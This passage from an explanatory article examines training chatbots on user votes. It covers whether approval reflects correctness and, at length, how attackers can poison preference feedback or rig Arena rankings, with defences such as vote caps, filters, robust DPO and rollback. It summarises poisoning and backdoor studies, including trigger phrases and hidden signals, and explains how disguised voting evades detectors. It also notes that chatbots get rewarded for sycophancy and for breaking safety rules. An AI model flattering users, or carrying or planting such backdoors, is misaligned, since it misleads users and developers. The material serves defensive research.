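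In ordinary use, the chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so no single answer receives 71 votes. The reward model instead pools votes on similar questions, which means it also learns any misconception the voters share.

### Testing the votes, subject by subject

A developer can identify the subjects with this problem by having experts judge a sample of the answers that users judged. It should ask randomly chosen users to judge answers, since unprompted votes are unrepresentative. The experts should see neither the user's vote nor the source of the answer. In Shekar's study, three physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them lower for accuracy and completeness than the doctors' answers. Six physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's and doctors' answers similarly.

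The comparison requires two rates for each subject: how often users approve of answers that experts call good, and how often they approve of answers that experts call bad. The higher the first rate is relative to the second, the more strongly a user's approval indicates that an answer is good. If half of all answers are good, the chance that an approved answer is good is the first rate divided by the sum of the two.

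Kongsilp reports such figures from the customer service test. The small models handled 292 conversations before any training, and the judge checked whether each simulated customer's closing words expressed approval.

| Subject | Approval of good results | Approval of bad results | Chance that an approved result is good, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service, simulated customers | 50% | 6% | 89% |
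| GPT-3's medical answers, members of the public | 95% | 87% | 52% |
| Airline service, simulated customers | 6% | 30% | 17% |

The customer service figures are rough because the judge found only 34 approvals. Still, the difference between retail and airlines is striking, since the same AI model played all the customers. One likely reason is that the correct response to some airline requests was a refusal, and people seldom give warm thanks for a refusal. Maria's question is similar, because the correct answer tells her not to take the pill she has in the cupboard.

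A developer with these results could train on the votes about retail service but shouldn't treat the votes about medicine as evidence that an answer is correct. For the airline votes, the developer should find out why customers thanked the model when it failed. Simply reversing those votes might teach the model to refuse everything.

Subjects need to be fairly narrow, because an average for all of medicine would hide the extremes. Clinicians in Elhassan's study failed almost no answers in general surgery or endocrinology, but failed 38% in pathology and 90% on ECGs.

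The test is more expensive in specialized subjects. Having a doctor judge 200 medical answers costs $3,700 to $18,000 at the pace and rates used earlier, before the vendor's margin. If only 10% of the answers are bad, the sample contains about 20 of them, and the estimate of how often users approve of bad answers could be off by 22 percentage points either way. The developer can get a better estimate from the same hours of the doctor's time by using an AI grader to flag suspicious answers, sending the doctor 100 of those and 100 others, and correcting for the uneven sampling.

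#### Asking about what users can observe

When the test shows that users can't judge correctness, the developer can ask them questions they can answer. Maria can say whether the answer took account of everything she told the chatbot. If it ignored her warfarin, she may notice, even though she doesn't know why it matters. She can also say, without any medical knowledge, whether she understood the answer, whether it was too long and what she plans to do next. If she says she plans to take ibuprofen, the developer knows that the answer failed.

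Developers should use the replies to each question separately in training. "I understood it" can raise an answer's score for clarity but should not affect its score for accuracy. Combining all the replies into one number loses this distinction, as a thumbs-up rating does.

#### Asking again once the outcome is known

Some users learn later whether the advice was right, such as when a programmer's code crashes or a landlord rejects a tenant's letter. Kongsilp points out that returned goods and cancelled bookings can reveal failures that the customer didn't see at the time. The developer should ask what happened rather than whether the user is still satisfied. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that had misjudged their conflict. A developer that relies on long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned to, could therefore keep rewarding sycophancy unless its users discover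 the consequences.

User-reported outcomes are a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose that one in 100 people who take ibuprofen with warfarin has a serious bleed within a week (an invented figure). The other 99 will report no harm, and many will add that their headache went away. The person who bled may be in hospital and not reply, so the follow-up would make the dangerous answer look excellent. Follow-ups also come too late for many legal questions, since a contract clause may go untested for years, so the developer still needs experts for these questions.

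#### Weighting votes by demonstrated skill

Some users can judge well, and a developer can give their votes more weight. If users' mistakes are independent and the two answers are equally likely to be the better one, the best weight for a user who is right with probability p is:

weight = log( p / (1 − p) )

A user who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.2, so the first counts as much as eleven of the second. A user who guesses gets zero. The formula gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time, but setting that weight to zero is safer because the developer may have measured the user's skill badly.

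Measuring one person's skill takes more data than most users will ever provide. Someone who gets 11 of 20 test questions right could have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 75%. Measuring groups, such as users who say they are nurses, is more realistic. Each person's feedback can start with the group's weight and move away from it only as evidence about that person accumulates. The weight should apply only to the subject tested, because a nurse who judges drug questions well may know nothing about leases.

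The test must compare users' judgments with those of experts or with known outcomes. Comparing users with one another is cheaper, but if most of them share a misconception, those who hold it most consistently get the highest weights. The developer can test volunteers who know they are taking a test, or have doctors judge the answers Maria has already voted on. It should not show her a dangerous answer to see whether she notices. Weighting votes also gives dishonest users a reason to vote honestly until their votes count for more, and then misuse that influence.

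### Preferences that experts should not overrule

One objection to this procedure is that experts may overrule users on matters that users should decide. Maria might want two sentences when a doctor would insist on two paragraphs, or accept a small risk that the doctor would not take. Elhassan's clinicians chose partly on length and clarity, which patients can also judge, and experts disagree with each other about much else. Giving experts' choices priority would sometimes replace users' tastes with the experts' own.

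The developer can avoid much of this by limiting experts to questions that have a right answer. The doctors remove answers that are false or dangerous, and users choose among those that remain. If three answers all correctly advise Maria against ibuprofen, her vote should decide whether she gets the brief, detailed or sympathetic one. This fits the view in Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers collect preferences to train models on questions where no answer is simply correct.

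Questions about risk are harder to divide between experts and users. A doctor can estimate how much ibuprofen raises Maria's chance of a bleed, but not how much a day without pain is worth to her. The doctor should reject an answer that misstates the risk, but not one that states it correctly and leaves the decision to Maria. If a developer tells doctors to mark down every answer they wouldn't give their own patients, the ratings won't distinguish between these two kinds of answer.

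Votes are also an imperfect record of what users want. Lambert notes that people's preferences change over time and with how a question is asked, and that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy flattery and still want a chatbot that doesn't flatter. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A developer can ask users, outside any particular conversation, how bluntly they want the chatbot to disagree with them, and follow that choice even when it conflicts with votes they cast during an argument.

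Users who gave Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version low marks may still have had a fair complaint. They were discussing plastics and the four-day week, and no panel of experts could have told them the right opinion on either. They were the best judges of whether the chatbot was disrespectful, and if they found that it was, the developer should use their ratings to change how it disagrees with users.

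## Protecting user feedback from deliberate manipulation

The users in the previous section approved of bad answers by mistake, but others may do so on purpose. Suppose a company sells a herbal painkiller that makes warfarin more dangerous, and wants chatbots to tell people like Maria that the product is safe. It could try data poisoning, deliberately supplying training data or feedback that makes a model behave wrongly.

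With an ordinary account, the company controls what it asks and how it votes, but not what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot always warns against the painkiller, the company has no false answer to upvote. Attackers in earlier research usually had more control. Two papers from 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* and Fu and colleagues' *PoisonBench*, showed that poisoned preference comparisons can change a model's behaviour, but their attackers supplied the answers as well as the questions. A dishonest contractor at a data vendor might be able to do that, but a user can't.

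### What a user can do with prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way round this limit. They simulated a user whose requests made the model about equally likely to give its ordinary answer or a false one. The user upvoted the false answers and downvoted the ordinary ones. The even split matters because the user can upvote a false answer only when it appears, and upvoting one that already appears every time would change the model little. Capable models also comply with such requests. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts.

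The effect spreads to other conversations because making a false sentence more probable after a contrived request changes parameters that the model also uses to answer plain questions about the same subject. The effect was stronger when the contrived request also contained the plain question.

Most of the experiments mixed 200 poisoned items with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model with KTO, which learns from single votes.

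| False content | Poisoned items | Type of test | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| Invented financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 34% | 81% |
| Invented financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary items | Choice of two answers | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open answer | Not reported | 60% |
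| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open answer | Not reported | 16% |

The model had two answers to choose from, so a rate of 51% means that it chose about at random, whereas before it had nearly always rejected the invented animal. It clearly preferred the false claim only when the requests included the plain question, which raised the rate to 65%. The effect on financial news became statistically significant at about 100 poisoned items.

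The results for open answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, were mixed. The insecure code skipped a check that a website is genuine, but without a starting rate, it is unclear how much of the 60% the attack caused. Invented facts rarely surfaced. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 items were poisoned, the model still answered from its earlier knowledge. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. A false claim about a painkiller could fit either case, and the experiments did not include medical advice.

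The effect was also much smaller under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The false claim appeared in about 11% of two-way choices and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 65%. The models had about seven billion parameters. The researchers assembled the votes themselves instead of casting them on a live service, and they used no filters or limits on voting. The study shows that the weakness exists, but not that one person could change ChatGPT this way.

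### Whether the number or the share of poisoned items matters

Even if a large service collects millions of votes, 100 false ones can change what a reward model learns about a question that has few honest votes. Suppose 100 users compare an answer that warns against the painkiller with one that recommends it, and 90 prefer the warning. A reward model that fits these votes gives the warning a 90% chance of winning. If the company adds 100 false votes for the recommendation, the warning has 90 votes out of 200, and its chance falls to 45%. A million more votes about recipes and cover letters would do little to restore it. If 1,000 users had compared the two answers and 90% had preferred the warning, the same 100 false votes would lower its chance only to 82%.

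Hillel and colleagues explain their results similarly. Poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. This would explain why 10,000 ordinary items did so little to dilute 100 poisoned ones. It also suggests that obscure subjects are the easiest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in other kinds of training. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also trained finished chatbots on examples of obeying harmful requests that contained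 a secret phrase. The result again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But the attacker wrote all the poisoned material, and the team did not test training on votes or comparisons.

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered in German to 72% of messages that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Their explanation is that when every example mentions Michael, training doesn't link the odd behaviour to his name, and that the ordinary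 lists provide the missing contrast.

The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned lists and was strongest when the clean lists closely resembled the poisoned ones. In a separate test with the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all were. These models learned by imitating examples, so training on votes may work differently. But a developer that tests a suspicious batch of feedback in isolation could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

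Poisoned preference comparisons have had weaker effects than poisoned example answers. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used DPO to train two models on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured hostile remarks about AI. Before training, both models made such remarks in 1% of answers to new questions about AI. Afterwards, Pythia-2.8B did so in 30% and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%. When the researchers trained models to imitate example answers instead, their attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. DPO taught both models to rate the hostile answer as more probable in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they wrote such answers far less often. Wu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data under DPO, so their results don't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their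 share of the data.

A skilled attacker can also choose the most damaging preference pairs. *DPOison-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes an attacker who generates candidate pairs, estimates how much each would change the model under DPO and keeps the most effective ones. This attack requires much more access than a user has.

A large total number of votes therefore does little to protect a developer that trains on them from manipulation. The developer should count votes by subject and be most careful with subjects where a few dozen accounts could outnumber everyone else.

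### Rigged rankings

Attackers can also manipulate votes on Arena, the public ranking of models. Arena doesn't name the models behind the answers, so an attacker who wants to promote a model first has to recognise it. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simple word counts can identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations with past votes, 322 false votes moved the fifth-ranked model to fourth, and 3,127 moved it to first. Reaching first place took about 206,000 requests because most pairs of answers didn't include one from the chosen model.

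*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can raise a model's rank more efficiently by also voting on pairs that don't include it. Arena calculates all its scores together with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a vote between two other models can change the chosen model's position. For example, if the chosen model has often beaten a rival, a vote that raises the rival's score makes those wins count for more. In a simulation with 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 votes cast this way raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the same number were cast only on pairs that included the chosen model.

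In early 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. A rigged ranking misleads people who are choosing a model, but it doesn't change any model unless a developer trains on the votes.

### Whether anyone has done this to a deployed chatbot

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone changing a deployed chatbot by poisoning its user votes. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists feedback poisoning as a threat, but that doesn't show that anyone has done it. The nearest real example is the users Liu and colleagues found praising a chatbot for breaking its safety rules. Those users probably weren't thinking about training, but a model trained on their praise would still learn the wrong behavior, so developers have to deal with such feedback whatever the user intended.

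The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake by the chatbot, and outsiders rarely know which votes a developer used.

### Limiting votes per account

The simplest defence is to cap how many votes from one account can enter training. If the cap is five, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned items must have 20 accounts. The table also includes 5,000 items, the number that made invented facts appear in 16% of open answers.

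| Votes counted per account | Accounts needed for 100 items | Accounts needed for 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 |

A cap of five votes per account would rarely affect honest users. Tencent's volunteers clicked dislike once per 615 conversations, and at that rate a user would need about 3,000 conversations to reach five dislikes. However, the cap must apply to all the votes used in one round of training. If it resets every month and the developer trains on a year's votes, each account can contribute 60, and two accounts are enough for 100 items.

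One person can create 20 free accounts in an afternoon unless the provider makes them harder to get. When researchers examined Arena, it already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and puzzles that are difficult for software. The researchers concluded that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. A developer could also require a phone number, which means collecting more personal data, or count only votes from paying customers, which leaves out most users of a free chatbot.

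### Making accounts earn trust

A developer can also ignore an account's votes until it has built up a record. Suppose votes count only after the account has judged 20 test answers as experts did. The company would then have to supply 400 correct judgments before the votes of all 20 of its accounts counted. Those judgments take effort, and the developer can use them.

But an AI model could supply the correct judgments, and the company could buy accounts that other people have built up. Trusted accounts could also keep voting honestly on everything except the painkiller. Min and colleagues found that this sort of disguise works against a detector that looks for accounts with abnormal voting patterns. When an attacker made about 20% of its votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain in the ranking. This is another reason to limit trust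 to the subject in which the account earned it, and to keep a cap on old accounts.

### Discarding suspicious votes

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depended on contrived requests, so a developer could discard votes on requests that set up the false answer in advance. A list of forbidden phrases would be easy to avoid, because Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings and the effect did not depend on any single one. It would be better to check whether the user supplied the claim that the chatbot repeated. If so, the vote provides little information about the chatbot's own judgment. This check would also remove honest votes on translations, edited text and fiction, but a developer could still use those votes to judge style.

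Other filters are based on voting patterns. Some attackers in Min's simulations chose the same option whenever the model they were promoting was absent. Suspending accounts that cast 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain from one such method. An attacker can avoid this rule by voting at random on pairs that don't include the promoted model.

A filter can also reject votes for an unlikely winner. Min and colleagues discarded votes for the weaker model when past results gave the stronger one at least a 70% chance of winning, but the most effective attacks still raised the chosen model by six or seven places. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to discard votes that contradict the reward model's confident predictions, but this would also discard the vote of a pharmacist who notices that the chatbot is confidently wrong about ibuprofen.

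Monitoring all the votes on a subject together avoids some of these problems. If a herbal painkiller normally receives two votes a month and suddenly receives 100 from new accounts, the developer can hold those votes back and ask a doctor to read the answers. An obscure subject is easy to poison because it receives few votes, but this also makes a sudden increase easy to see. A patient attacker could spread the votes over a year, but would have to keep the accounts open for longer.

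### Training that tolerates false votes

Some training methods limit the damage without identifying the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much harm each comparison would do if its recorded choice were false. In the simple models they study, switching the preferred and rejected answers always changes the comparison's pull on the parameters by the same amount:

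impact = β × ‖ψ(A) − ψ(B)‖

Here ψ converts an answer and its question into a list of numbers, ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two such lists, and β is the same setting as in the DPO formula. The developer can calculate the impact before training, without knowing which choices are false, then estimate K, the largest number of choices that could be false, and remove the K comparisons with the highest impact. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

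The researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on the original data. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the highest impact, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removing comparisons helped much less against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target, where the distance was 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a method that only penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point.

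Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test. With smaller attacks, their methods could do more harm than the false votes, because they also discard honest comparisons. Setting K too low loses the mathematical guarantee, and setting it too high throws away good data. The highest-impact comparisons are between very different answers, such as a warning about warfarin and an assurance that ibuprofen is harmless, and these are often the ones a developer most needs. The method may suit a small collection from an untrusted source, but it is probably a poor choice for millions of votes with a few hundred false ones.

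### Rules that reward honest voting

A voting rule can sometimes remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five users want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words, and the developer sets the length to the average, 200. The user who wants 300 words can ask for 1,000 and raise the average to 340. If the developer uses the middle value instead, the length stays at 200 however much that user exaggerates.

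Few questions about a chatbot's answers lie on a single scale like this. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that with three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Even a rule that makes people vote for what they want would not solve the problem of the painkiller company, because the company wants the chatbot to recommend its product and the rule would record that preference accurately. Paying users when their votes match experts' judgments may not deter the company either, since it may earn more from sales than from the payments.

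It is more useful for doctors to remove false answers before users choose among the rest, because the company's votes can then influence only the length and tone of the warning. The developer still has to test the trained model, because votes meant to affect style can also change the model's factual claims.

### Testing each update and undoing it

General tests are unlikely to reveal the damage. In one of Hillel's experiments, the model scored 63.2% on a short test of general knowledge before training and 62.9% after learning false claims. The training that made Qwen2.5-7B more hostile to AI also raised its helpfulness score by 18.3 points.

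The developer should instead ask the old and new versions the same plain questions about the subjects users voted on, and look for factual claims that changed. If the new version makes a false claim in 16% of its answers, 20 answers have a 97% chance of including it at least once. At a rate of 5%, the developer needs about 60 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Multiple-choice questions can give an earlier warning, since false claims in Hillel's experiments appeared in multiple-choice answers long before they appeared in open ones.

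These tests work only if the developer asks about the right subject. They can also miss behaviour that depends on a hidden signal, as with the model that answered Michael in German but behaved normally with everyone else.

Once a test fails, the developer can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Continuing to train on clean data is less dependable, because in Souly's experiments it weakened planted behaviour slowly and at different rates. To choose which version to restore, the developer has to know which one first contained the false votes. Cursor can release a new version of its coding assistant every five hours, so a problem found after a week could go back about 34 versions. If the developer has recorded which account supplied each vote, it can restore the last good version and retrain without votes from suspect accounts. Otherwise, it has to discard all feedback collected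 since that version.

### When privacy hides the attacker

Nearly all these checks depend on knowing who cast each vote or what the conversation contained, so measures that hide this information from the developer also protect attackers. In randomised response, for example, each user's phone reverses one vote in four at random. The developer then corrects the totals for the reversals, and this correction gives extra weight to anyone who cheats by sending only unreversed votes.

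Suppose 900 honest users judge an answer that recommends the painkiller, and 20% of them approve. The company adds 100 approvals. Without the random reversals, the developer sees 280 approvals in 1,000 votes, or 28%. With the reversals, about 315 of the honest users' phones send approvals. The company changes its own software to skip the reversals, so all 100 of its approvals get through and the total is 415. The developer's correction then gives (0.415 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 33%, which is 13 points above the honest users' 20%, compared with 8 points without the reversals.

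The random reversals also make it harder to identify dishonest accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts each judge five answers that doctors have also judged. For simplicity, assume that 20 attackers are always wrong and everyone else is always right. If the developer sees the true votes, it can identify all 20 attackers. If each phone reverses each vote with 25% probability, a rule that flags accounts with at least three wrong votes will flag about 18 attackers and about 1,030 honest users.

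Federated training can hide even more from the developer. If encryption lets the developer see only the sum of many phones' contributions, the developer can't inspect a contrived request or remove one account's votes afterwards. The developer can still cap each account's votes by giving it five digital tokens that the developer can verify but not trace to the account. Such tokens can't help the developer build up trust in an account, because that requires linking the account's votes over time.

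Adding the noise during training creates less conflict because the developer can still check individual votes, and differential privacy limits how much any one account can change the finished model. If ε is 1 for each account, one account can make any result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. But the limits multiply when accounts work together, so the limit for 20 accounts is e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high to offer any protection.

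A developer can therefore keep the original votes on a restricted system long enough to check them, add noise during training, and then delete the votes. Deleting them after 30 days protects Maria better than keeping them for a year. But if the developer discovers the painkiller campaign in the second month, it can no longer tell which accounts took part.
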